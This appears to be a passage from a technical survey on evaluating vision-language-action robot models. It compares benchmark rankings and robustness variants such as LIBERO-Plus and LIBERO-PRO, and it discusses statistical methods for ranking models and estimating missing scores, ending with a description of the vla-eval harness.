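| Layout | π0.5, N1.7, π0, N1.6, π0-FAST | N1.7, π0.5, N1.6, π0, π0-FAST | π0.5, N1.7, π0, π0-FAST, N1.6 |
| Wording | π0.5, π0, π0-FAST, N1.7, N1.6 | π0.5, N1.7, N1.6, π0, π0-FAST | π0.5, N1.7, π0-FAST, π0, N1.6 |

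In tests with altered appearance, GR00T N1.6 comes second in SimplerEnv and last in the other two simulators. π0.5 is more consistent, coming first in seven of the nine rankings and never below third.

The researchers also replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hotdog. This changed the models' success rates but not their order. They conclude that the simulator matters more for the ranking than the exact object. That is plausible, but they checked only one task in one simulator. The rankings are also based on 20 attempts per task, and they don't show how far apart the models' success rates are.

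### General vision-language skill as a predictor

Most VLAs start from a vision-language model (VLM), so a VLM's scores on ordinary questions about images might predict its robot results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine VLMs in *VLM4VLA*. They gave each VLM the same single camera image and the same small output network, which added less than 1% to its parameters. They trained each model separately for CALVIN, SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks and LIBERO-Long, using the same recipe for all nine models on each benchmark.

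| VLM | CALVIN (tasks completed, 0 to 5) | SimplerEnv, WidowX (%) | LIBERO-Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 3.94 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.86 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
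| KosMos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

General VLM scores correlated with the robot results at 0.84 on CALVIN, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO-Long. KosMos-2, the smallest of the nine VLMs, came last on CALVIN, first on SimplerEnv and second on LIBERO-Long.

The three robot benchmarks agree with one another no better. In the table, the rank correlation is −0.65 between CALVIN and SimplerEnv, 0.28 between CALVIN and LIBERO-Long, and 0.19 between SimplerEnv and LIBERO-Long. With nine models, even −0.65 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Much of the SimplerEnv order is also noise, since the gap between first and last is 16 points, with a margin of error of about 14. The table is good evidence that a high CALVIN score doesn't guarantee a high SimplerEnv score, but weak evidence that models with higher CALVIN scores tend to have lower SimplerEnv scores.

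The correlation of 0.84 also calls for caution. For the six Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues averaged official results on 18 benchmarks. The other three models lacked most of those results, so the researchers used between one and four tests per model and lowered the scores by an unstated amount. All six Qwen models beat the other three on CALVIN, which probably accounts for most of the correlation. Among the Qwen3 models, the smallest did best.

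Starting from a pretrained VLM still works much better than starting from random weights. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5VL-3B from random weights, its CALVIN score fell from 3.86 to 1.38. But further training on robot-related questions didn't help. Training on one such dataset raised the same model's score on that dataset's test by 60%, but its CALVIN score fell slightly, to 3.76.

Ye and colleagues found a more consistent pattern when they trained one checkpoint on all their benchmarks. Replacing the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with the 4-billion version raised the WidowX score from 52.1% to 70.2% and the RoboCasa-GR1 score from 50.7% to 57.3%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same change raised the WidowX score but lowered the other two scores. The two groups' recipes differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. For now, the effect of a better VLM seems to depend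 on how developers turn it into a robot model.

### One checkpoint for four benchmarks

Ye and colleagues propose "all-in-one" evaluation, modelled on how developers test language models. A developer trains one checkpoint on the combined training data of LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa-GR1, then runs it on all four benchmarks without further fine-tuning.

The robots need different numbers of commands at each step. A single arm may need seven, while a humanoid with two arms and hands needs many more. Ye and colleagues pad every list of commands with zeros to a length of 32, and the model has to learn which ones matter for each robot. This worked at least as well as two more elaborate schemes. On RoboCasa-GR1, padding with zeros scored 57.3%, a separate output network for each robot 53.5%, and a shared format for all robots' movements 52.3%.

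The generalist scores less than two points above or below the specialists on LIBERO, SimplerEnv and RoboTwin. On RoboCasa-GR1 it scores 57.3% against the specialist's 53.8%. It does better on 15 of the 24 tasks, worse on eight and the same on one. So one set of weights can control five simulated robots about as well as separate sets can.

The 3.5-point gain on RoboCasa-GR1 may come from more computing power rather than the other robots' data. Batch size is the number of training examples a model processes before each update of its weights. The specialist's settings imply a batch of 256. At that size the generalist scored 48.3%, and it reached 57.3% only with a batch of 512. Ye and colleagues treat the specialists as the fairer comparison with other models at similar budgets. They trained the generalist on 64 GPUs, compared with 8 for the LIBERO specialist, so a small university group may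 not be able to follow the protocol.

All-in-one evaluation ensures that the scores under one model name come from one checkpoint, but it doesn't test whether the model can handle an environment or robot missing from its training. A developer could test this by training on three of the benchmarks and evaluating on the fourth. Ye and colleagues report no such test. They ran StarVLA-α on real robots, but after training it on data for those tasks.

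### When data from other robots does harm

Ye and colleagues also tested whether pretraining on a large collection of robot recordings helps before fine-tuning. They added one round of this pretraining to StarVLA-α and kept the other settings fixed. The RoboTwin scores below are for clean scenes after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations per task, and the RoboCasa-GR1 scores are after fine-tuning on 1,000 per task.

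| Added pretraining data | Recordings | RoboTwin 2.0 (%) | RoboCasa-GR1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.3 | 53.8 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 232,600 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| InternData-A1 | 630,000 | 63.6 | 35.4 |
| RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 25,000 | 79.7 | 33.3 |

Training on Open X-Embodiment, the dataset behind OpenVLA, cut the score on RoboCasa-GR1, which uses a humanoid robot, almost in half. InternData-A1, which includes some of the robots in RoboTwin, raised the RoboTwin score but lowered the humanoid score. RoboTwin's own data had the same effects, but stronger. A test on RoboTwin alone would have made both InternData-A1 and RoboTwin's data look like clear improvements.

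On RoboTwin, the 20-point loss from Open X-Embodiment shrank to 5 points after fine-tuning on another 500 randomised demonstrations per task. On RoboCasa-GR1, the loss was still 26 points after fine-tuning on 24,000 demonstrations.

This seems to conflict with the generalist's results, since that checkpoint also learned from several robots and lost almost no performance. The order of training may explain the difference. The generalist saw all the robots' data together, while the pretrained models trained on the other robots first and the target robot afterwards. The experiment shows that a model with broader training can do worse on a particular robot, so the breadth of a model's training data can't substitute for missing scores. It used only one architecture and one set of training settings, so it doesn't show that pretraining on Open X-Embodiment harms VLAs in general.

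### Small changes to LIBERO

Researchers can also test a model more widely by keeping the robot and tasks the same and changing the conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) created 10,030 variants of LIBERO's tasks by changing seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the noise in the images and the layout of the objects. The models in the table were trained on ordinary LIBERO data. The StarVLA-α row comes from Ye and colleagues, who followed the same protocol.

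| Model | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) | Camera changed | Starting pose changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-α, specialist | 97.9 | 77.8 | 48.7 | 63.4 | 94.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 93.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 42.9 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 81.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 81.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 73.2 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 34.8 |

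UniVLA beats π0-FAST by 10 points on LIBERO but loses by 19 on LIBERO-Plus, which alters LIBERO's scenes. Across all ten models that Fei and colleagues tested, however, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.82. LIBERO scores therefore predict fairly well which models will do well on the altered scenes, mainly because the weakest models are weak on both benchmarks. They are much less useful for predicting a model's actual LIBERO-Plus score. Six of the ten models score between 94% and 98% on LIBERO but between 43% and 70% on LIBERO-Plus.

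Rewording the instructions reduced success surprisingly little, so Fei and colleagues checked whether the models used the instructions at all. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the object tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell to nearly zero, and the models often still went for the original object. In the ordinary test, the scene alone can be enough to identify the task.

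*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for this. LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, with the objects moved by amounts almost too small to see. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further or changed the task slightly, the success rates of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 mostly fell from above 90% to near zero. In one example, the model still reached for a bottle of salad dressing after they had removed it. In another, the model could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both.

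π0.5 was the partial exception. It still succeeded in 38% of attempts on LIBERO's goal tasks after the objects had moved, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none. Ordinary LIBERO had hidden that difference.

These failures occurred in fine-tuned checkpoints, and the base models may not share them. A model fine-tuned on a few dozen demonstrations per task, with the objects in nearly the same places, gets little training in finding them elsewhere. More varied data can help a lot. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 recordings from altered scenes, its score with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. After such training, LIBERO-Plus no longer measures how well a model handles changes it wasn't trained on.

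Stray text that Ide and colleagues found in most of LIBERO-Plus's instructions may also account for a little of the drop on that benchmark. It can't explain the collapse when the camera is changed, and it doesn't affect LIBERO-PRO, which is a separate benchmark.

### Language, games and robots without fine-tuning

*Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiNet v1.0, the broadest test by type of task. The test covers six abilities: recognising objects, spatial reasoning, physical common sense, using software tools, cooperating in a game and controlling robots. Guruprasad and colleagues tested three models without fine-tuning: GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI; π0, a VLA; and Magma, a model trained on both robot and computer tasks.

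All three did badly on at least some of the tasks, in different ways:

- π0 answered questions by repeating the fragment "increa", and more than 90% of its answers on the vision and language tasks were invalid. In the cooking game Overcooked, it kept choosing the same two of the 36 possible pairs of moves, whatever was happening.
- Magma often gave coordinates when the question called for a word or a label.
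- GPT-5 did best on the vision and language tasks but poorly in Overcooked. Its score for using software tools, 37.4%, comes from a public leaderboard, as Guruprasad and colleagues didn't run that test themselves.

The result for π0 is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it looks. π0 can't produce text because its developers replaced the text output of PaliGemma, the VLM it starts from, with one for movements. Guruprasad and colleagues copied the weights of π0's vision-language part into an ordinary PaliGemma and used PaliGemma's text output. That output was trained to work with PaliGemma's original internal signals, which robot training had changed. The gibberish shows that the two parts no longer fit together, but the knowledge may still be there. Retraining only the text output would be a better check. The paper also gives no results for the unmodified PaliGemma on the same questions,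 so it's unclear how much of the failure, if any, is due to robot training.

The robot part of MultiNet tests a model on recordings, without running a robot or a simulator. The model sees a moment from a recording and gives the next movement, and the test measures how far that is from what the recorded robot did. This takes few resources and works for many robots, but it can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1), and the recorded robot went left. A model that goes right has an error of 2, while one that drives straight into the obstacle, at 0, has an error of only 1. The test also misses small errors that build up until the robot drops something.

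GPT-5 had the lowest error of the three models on robot control, but its prompt included the minimum, maximum and mean of many of the movements in the training data. A model given the mean can keep its error low by predicting movements near it, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 could control a robot better than π0. MultiNet provides stronger evidence that π0 and Magma can't switch between kinds of output without further training. But MultiNet covers only those three models, from 2024 and 2025, and newer general-purpose models have since done well in tests where the robot actually moves, as GPT-6 Astra did in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

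### Broader tests in late 2026

Newer models tend to be tested on more benchmarks, but many of the added ones are variants of LIBERO. *CogACT2* (November 2026) reports results on LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-Pro, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo. The first three use the same arm and largely the same scenes, and the other two are for two-armed robots. *CoT-WAM* (November 2026) still trains separate models for LIBERO, CALVIN and RoboCasa, then tests the LIBERO model unchanged on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro.

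Reusing a LIBERO checkpoint in this way takes little extra work, and it tests something that ordinary LIBERO doesn't. Scores are rising. *CIALLO* (2026) reports 80.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a checkpoint without further fine-tuning. That is 11 points higher than the best score Fei and colleagues reported a year earlier for models trained on ordinary LIBERO data. But the result still covers only one robot arm doing familiar tasks.

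*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each change at three strengths. GR00T-N1.7's success rate fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera moved further from its usual position. With distracting objects, its success rate rose from 72% at the weakest setting to 81.5% at the strongest, so a change that looks harder to a person isn't always harder for the model.

Some evaluators have stopped combining benchmarks into one score. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) keeps LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and a test of reworded instructions in separate tables. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the model ABot-M0 on RoboTwin, LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus, RoboCasa-GR1 and CALVIN, with separately trained checkpoints for most of them. They don't pool the scores, and they give no overall ranking while measurements are missing. Reporting scores separately avoids averages that depend on which tests a model took, and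 it leaves users to decide how much each environment matters.

General-purpose models that control robots through software can be tested on many more benchmarks, because they don't need a new checkpoint for each one. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) covers 13 manipulation benchmarks, including CALVIN, RLBench, RoboTwin 2.0, ManiSkill and two versions of RoboCasa. That is more than twice as many as any model has in Song and colleagues' tables. But it has only 183 test cases in all, with 50 from RoboTwin and ten or fewer from most of the other benchmarks. If each case is run once, a model that passes five out of ten has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. A test like this can show whether a model works at all on many benchmarks, but it can't rank two good models on any one of them.

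## Can missing scores be estimated from the scores that exist?

Researchers can estimate many missing scores for language models that already have many others, with a typical error of about five percentage points. The same methods are of little use for a robot model with one score, because they need several scores per model to learn how results on different benchmarks are correlated.

Methods for estimating missing scores rely on correlation between benchmarks, which is also the best reply to the worry about sparse coverage. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a few scores can stand in for the rest, and most of the empty cells in a score matrix don't matter much.

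### Ranking models with gaps in their results

The simplest way to handle missing scores is to average the scores each model has. This can rank model B above model A even when A scored higher on the only benchmark both were tested on.

| | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 70 | 40 | 67 |
| Model B | 88 | – | – | 88 |
| Model C | – | 65 | 30 | 48 |

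Himmi and colleagues avoid this by using only the order of the models on each benchmark. They consider every complete ranking that agrees with the known results and count them all equally. On the easy benchmark, A beat B, but C has no score, so three rankings are possible: C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C. A is ahead of C in two of the three, so A gets two thirds of a win over C. C is also ahead of B in two of the three, so C gets two thirds of a win over B.

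On both the medium and hard benchmarks, A beat C, and B could have placed anywhere. On each, A gets two thirds of a win over B, and B gets two thirds of a win over C. Over all three benchmarks, A has 5 wins, B has 2⅓ and C has 1⅔, so the final order is A, B, C. Ranking by total wins is called the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals it beats. Listing every possible ranking would be impractical for 20 models, which have more than two quintillion orders, but Himmi and colleagues derived formulas that give the same shares directly.

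This method uses only the order of the scores, so it can combine percentages with CALVIN's scale of 0 to 5. But it treats a one-point lead the same as a 30-point lead.

The method also doesn't account for the strength of the models a model is compared with. In the example, B ranks above C, though they have no benchmark in common, because B lost to A once and C lost to A twice. If C's developer had left out the hard benchmark, B and C would have tied. A developer can therefore still improve a model's rank by not publishing a losing score.

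To test the method, Himmi and colleagues took four collections of results on language tasks, deleted scores at random and measured how much the ranking changed. When they deleted between 5% and 40% of the scores, the new method's ranking changed less than the one from averaging, by more than 0.1 on a correlation scale from −1 to 1. The two methods picked the same best system in only 10% of trials on one collection (GLUE) and 52% on another (GEM).

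This test compares each method's ranking with the one the same method gives on the full data, so it measures stability but doesn't show which ranking is right. Gaps in real data also follow a pattern, and matrices of robot scores have far more of them, with more than 80% of the cells empty.

Himmi and colleagues also give a margin of error for each pair of models, which depends on how many benchmarks the two share. At a 5% risk of error, their formula requires one model to beat the other on six out of six shared benchmarks. No two robot models in Song and colleagues' tables share more than four. The method would still rank all 197 models, but no pair would pass this check.

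### A common ability scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, also uses the size of the scores. The approach resembles item response theory, which testers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score, as a share between 0 and 1, is

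score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve relating score to ability is S-shaped, so the same gain in ability adds many points near 50% and few near 0% or 100%. A steep slope means the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty, so a small gain in ability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the others. In the next invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the difficulty is 0 for the old benchmark and 2 for the new one.

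| | Ability | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 88% | – |
| Model B | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | 2 | – | 50% |

A is one unit of ability above B on the old benchmark, and C is one unit above B on the new one, so A and C have the same ability. The equation then predicts that A would score 50% on the new benchmark and C would score 88% on the old one. That one-unit gap corresponds to 15 points on the old benchmark and 23 on the new one, a difference that adding and subtracting percentages would not account for.

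But the example assumes the slopes are known. If the new benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would give it a difficulty of 1.5 and model C an ability of 1.5, which is below A's. Determining the slope takes at least two shared models of different ability. In Song and colleagues' tables, only one model, SGRv2, connects RLBench to any other benchmark. The data therefore don't determine where the other 23 RLBench models fall on the scale. The software would still place them, because it includes a small penalty that picks one answer when the data allow several.

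The scale has no natural zero or unit either, so the researchers fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The estimates come from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the scores its equation gives with the real ones. On average, the equation accounts for 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. Because the equation was fitted to these same scores, the percentages measure how well it matches existing scores rather than how well it predicts missing ones.

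A stronger check uses outside data on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The researchers fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the others. Ability, estimated by combining benchmarks, accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare.

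A single number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Several Claude models did better than the scale predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. New benchmarks on which almost every model scores near zero also look harder than they are, because the curve is flat there and the scores contain little information.

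Another weakness is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding new information. In robotics, LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro would count as three benchmarks, so skill with one arm in one set of scenes would dominate the scale.

The choice of models raises a bigger problem for robotics. The researchers avoided models that developers had heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, because the estimates of their ability could be unrepresentative. Most robot scores come from models optimised in this way. They also required at least four scores per model, and only two of the 197 models in Song and colleagues' tables have that many.

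### Predicting each missing score

Zeng and Papailiopoulos go further and predict the score in every empty cell. Their method, BenchPress, treats the score matrix as a table with a simple hidden pattern and works as follows:

1. It converts each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), known as the logit. A score of 50 becomes 0, 98 becomes 3.9 and 99 becomes 4.6. Going from 98 to 99 counts as much as going from 50 to 67, because both steps double the ratio of successes to failures.
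2. It rescales each benchmark so that the average model has 0 and a model one standard deviation above the average has 1.
3. It takes each model's average over its rescaled scores as a first prediction for that model's empty cells.
4. It corrects this prediction with two factors. Each model gets two numbers, u₁ and u₂, each benchmark gets two weights, v₁ and v₂, and the correction is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.
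5. It converts the result back to a percentage.

The model numbers and benchmark weights are not known in advance, so the software starts with random values. It finds the model numbers that best match the known scores, then holds those fixed while it improves the benchmark weights, and repeats the two steps until the values barely change. A penalty keeps the values small, and BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.

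Suppose a model is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, its two numbers are 0.5 and −0.4, and a benchmark's weights are 0.6 and 0.5. The correction is (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = 0.10, so the prediction is 0.8 + 0.10 = 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the logits on that benchmark have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted logit is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, which is a score of 79%.

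Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the method by hiding known scores and predicting them from the rest. They used the filtered matrix of 84 models, each with at least 15 scores.

| What BenchPress had to predict | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| Hidden scores of models already in the matrix | 4.6 |
| The other scores of each model, from five chosen benchmarks | 3.93 |
| The same, from five cheap benchmarks | 4.55 |
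| A newly released model, from one score | 9.20 |
| A newly released model, from five scores | 4.83 |
| A newly released model, from ten scores | 2.57 |

In the test on the first row, guessing the benchmark's average score gave a median error of 10 to 11 points, and adjusting that guess for the model's overall strength reduced the error to about 8. The two factors therefore predict scores considerably better than a simple ranking from strong to weak.

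The five benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked them one at a time, each time adding the benchmark that reduced the error most. They measured the 3.93 error on the same matrix they had used to pick the benchmarks, so the error would probably be somewhat higher on new models.

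The test on newly released models imitated real use. It covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress was trained only on older models and then given a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random.

The revealed scores count as predictions with zero error, which makes the last rows of the table look better than they are. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so once ten are revealed, nearly half of its errors are zero by definition, and its median error is 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so the zeros matter much less, and its median error with ten revealed scores is 5.7 points. With five revealed scores the effect is smaller, so the 4.83 is a fairer guide.

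Predictions also preserve most rankings. When BenchPress had predicted at least one of two models' scores on a benchmark, it put the models in the right order 83.8% of the time. This rose to 92.1% for pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. BenchPress was worse at identifying the best models, recovering 72.4% of the true top tenth on a typical benchmark.

The median error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. The range around a prediction has to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time, so a prediction of 70% means roughly 56% to 84%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos can tell in advance which predictions are more reliable, and the most reliable fifth had a median error of 1.83 points. BenchPress is therefore useful for deciding which benchmarks to run next, but much less useful for choosing between two leading models that are three points apart.

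When asked to predict scores from a few similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points if the prompt named the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 if it didn't. With the names, it may have relied partly on memorized published results, so 4.70 is the fairer figure to compare with BenchPress.

### What the first factor measures

The first factor in the language-model scores is close to overall strength. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with it. The second factor separates benchmarks on coding and long documents from those on web search and competition mathematics.

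They chose two factors because two gave the lowest error on hidden scores, even when they removed the newest 17 models together and predicted their scores from older models. They also report that two factors account for more than 90% of the variation in every complete block of the matrix they examined. This is weaker evidence because some of the blocks are tiny. One has six models and 13 benchmarks, and six models can differ from one another in at most five independent ways, so two factors were bound to account for much of the variation.

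Krakauer compares the first factor with g, the "general intelligence" that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The first factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. Krakauer found that it accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks.

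Part of that 90% comes from general improvement over time. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so benchmark scores rise together whatever the benchmarks measure. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 77%, which is still high, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive.

A strong first factor doesn't prove that one underlying ability produces the scores. As Krakauer notes, language models share much of their training text, and their developers tune them for the same well-known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together. Missing scores can be estimated without knowing the cause, as long as the pattern lasts. The cause matters for a new kind of model or task, because a pattern that comes from shared training text or tuning may disappear when those change.

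Krakauer sees signs of such a change. The first factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 77% among those from April to September 2024, as developers began to specialise. But each figure rests on only seven models, so the fall could easily be due to chance. BenchPress doesn't seem to have become less accurate, since its median error on the larger matrix of August 2026 was 4.43 points, slightly lower than before. But it does need recent data, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their models less accurately from the oldest third than from the middle third.

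Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities off against others, because most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once the first factor is removed. The average correlation is then −0.24, but removing the factor would produce an average of about −0.25 anyway, because it weights the five benchmarks almost equally and its removal makes each model's five leftover scores add up to about zero. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. The individual correlations do suggest two groups of skills, since school arithmetic and GPQA's science questions correlate at −0.80, while competition mathematics and GPQA correlate at +0.59.

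Work on benchmark overlap supports the factor results but has a similar limitation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 127 of 132 benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with another benchmark. They warn that some of these matches mean little. A test of office work (GDPval) and a test of web search (WideSearch) correlate at 0.99, but only five models, all leading ones, have scores on both. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks reach 0.85 by chance about 7% of the time, so comparing one benchmark with 20 unrelated ones would produce at least one match about three times in four.

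In another, more convincing experiment, they removed all the benchmarks on the same subject as the one they were predicting, such as every other mathematics test, and found no detectable change in accuracy. BenchPress therefore doesn't work just by copying scores from near-duplicate benchmarks on the same topic.

### Scores that nobody published

All these errors come from cells that somebody chose to fill, which may differ from the empty ones, the cells that matter in practice.

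Suppose a model's scores on different benchmarks vary around its general level in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its developer publishes every score above that level and withholds the rest. On average, the published scores are then 4 points above the general level and the withheld ones are 4 points below it. A method that learns from the published scores will overestimate the withheld ones by about 8 points on average. Testing the method on published scores that were hidden from it can't detect this, because those scores are also above the general level. The test would also understate the method's typical error, because the published scores vary less than the full set.

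This is an extreme case, and there is little evidence that developers choose benchmarks this way. Still, Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented in their matrix, which means the usual mathematical guarantees for this kind of method don't hold.

BenchPress had a median error of 2.87 points on a matrix from HELM, whose team ran the tests itself, so developers had little influence over which cells are full. Guessing the benchmark's median score gave an error of 4.12. BenchPress therefore still helps when selection by developers is not a problem, but it reduced the error by only about 1.3 points. The reduction was larger on Every Eval Ever, a public collection of results from many sources, where the error fell from 7.00 points to 2.89.

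The minimum of 15 scores per model is another concern, because it excludes the models for which predictions would be most useful. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped the minimum, the median error rose only from 4.63 to 4.92 points. This is reassuring about moderately tested models, but it is almost no evidence about models with one score, because hiding that score leaves nothing to predict from. Well-tested models also dominate the median, since each model counts once for every score it has.

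The direct way to find out would be to pick empty cells at random, write down the predictions and then run the tests.

### Robot models with one score

One score isn't enough to place a robot model on two factors. Suppose LIBERO has the weights 1 and 1, RoboCasa has the weights 1 and −1, and a model is one standard deviation above the mean on LIBERO. This simplified example leaves out the model's own average and assumes that RoboCasa's logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each row of this table matches the LIBERO score exactly.

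| Factor 1 | Factor 2 | LIBERO (sum of the two) | RoboCasa (difference) | Predicted RoboCasa score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 27% |

If a model's only score is one standard deviation above the mean, BenchPress predicts that it will be one standard deviation above the mean on every other benchmark too. The model's average equals that one score, which leaves nothing for the two factors to explain, so the correction is zero. This prediction assumes that the model's standing is the same on every benchmark, which is what a reader of a single score wants to find out.

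In Ye and colleagues' comparison, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6 score almost the same on LIBERO but differ by up to 31 points on SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks. Predicting WidowX scores from LIBERO alone would give all three models almost the same score, with an error of about 15 points or more for at least one.

Adding more models with only one score each wouldn't help, because each new model adds at least one unknown along with its score. The next table compares the number of scores with the number of values each method has to estimate. The ability scale has one value per model and two per benchmark, while the two-factor method has two per model and two per benchmark. Both counts leave out the few values that cancel out, and the two-factor count also leaves out the averages from steps 2 and 3.

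| | Scores | Values to estimate | Scores per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability scale, language models | 1,324 | 253 | 5.2 |
| Two factors, language models | 2,604 | 430 | 6.1 |
| Ability scale, robot models in Song and colleagues' tables | 276 | 211 | 1.3 |
| Two factors, robot models in Song and colleagues' tables | 276 | 406 | 0.7 |

Fitting two factors to the robot tables would require estimating more values than there are scores. Fitting a single ability per model is barely possible in theory, but most of the models have only one score, which only determines that model's ability.

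It is also unclear whether robot benchmarks have a strong first factor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list robotics among the areas where nobody has yet tested their approach. In a rough calculation from the small comparisons in the previous section, the first factor accounts for 81% of the variation in rank among the six models with scores on LIBERO and both SimplerEnv robots. That looks like the language-model pattern, though two of the three tests come from the same benchmark. For the nine models that Zhang and colleagues trained on CALVIN, SimplerEnv and LIBERO-Long, the first factor accounts for 55%, about what three unrelated benchmarks would give with so few models. In this second group, the factor doesn't measure overall strength either, since models that rank high on it do well on CALVIN and badly on SimplerEnv.

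The 26 models with scores on both LIBERO and SimplerEnv are the best place in the existing data to look for a general factor, but they would give only a rough estimate. If the measured correlation between the two benchmarks were 0.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.74.

More data of the same kind would narrow that interval, but all three methods could still only fill gaps in columns that already contain scores.

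## How do shared evaluation harnesses and result databases work?

An evaluation harness is software that runs many models on many benchmarks through one interface. Developers don't have to write test code for every combination, so filling in missing scores takes less work. But a harness can only test released checkpoints, and many pairs of robot model and benchmark have no public checkpoint. A result database stores scores from many sources in one format, along with the settings used to produce them, which makes existing scores easier to find and compare.

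### One attempt in vla-eval

Choi and colleagues split their harness, vla-eval, into two programs. The benchmark runs in a Docker container, a package that includes the exact versions of all the software it needs. The model runs in the other program, the model server, with its own software. The LIBERO benchmark can therefore keep its old version of Python while the model uses a newer one.

The two programs exchange only messages. Each message contains its type (an observation, an action, or the start or end of an attempt), the data, a sequence number and the time. One attempt at a LIBERO task works like this:

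1. The benchmark's `reset` function puts the robot and the objects in their starting positions.
2. `make_obs` packs the camera image and the instruction into a message for the model server.
3. The model's `predict` function turns that message into a movement. For OpenVLA, it takes the first camera image, puts the instruction into a question that begins "What action should the robot take to", and runs the model.
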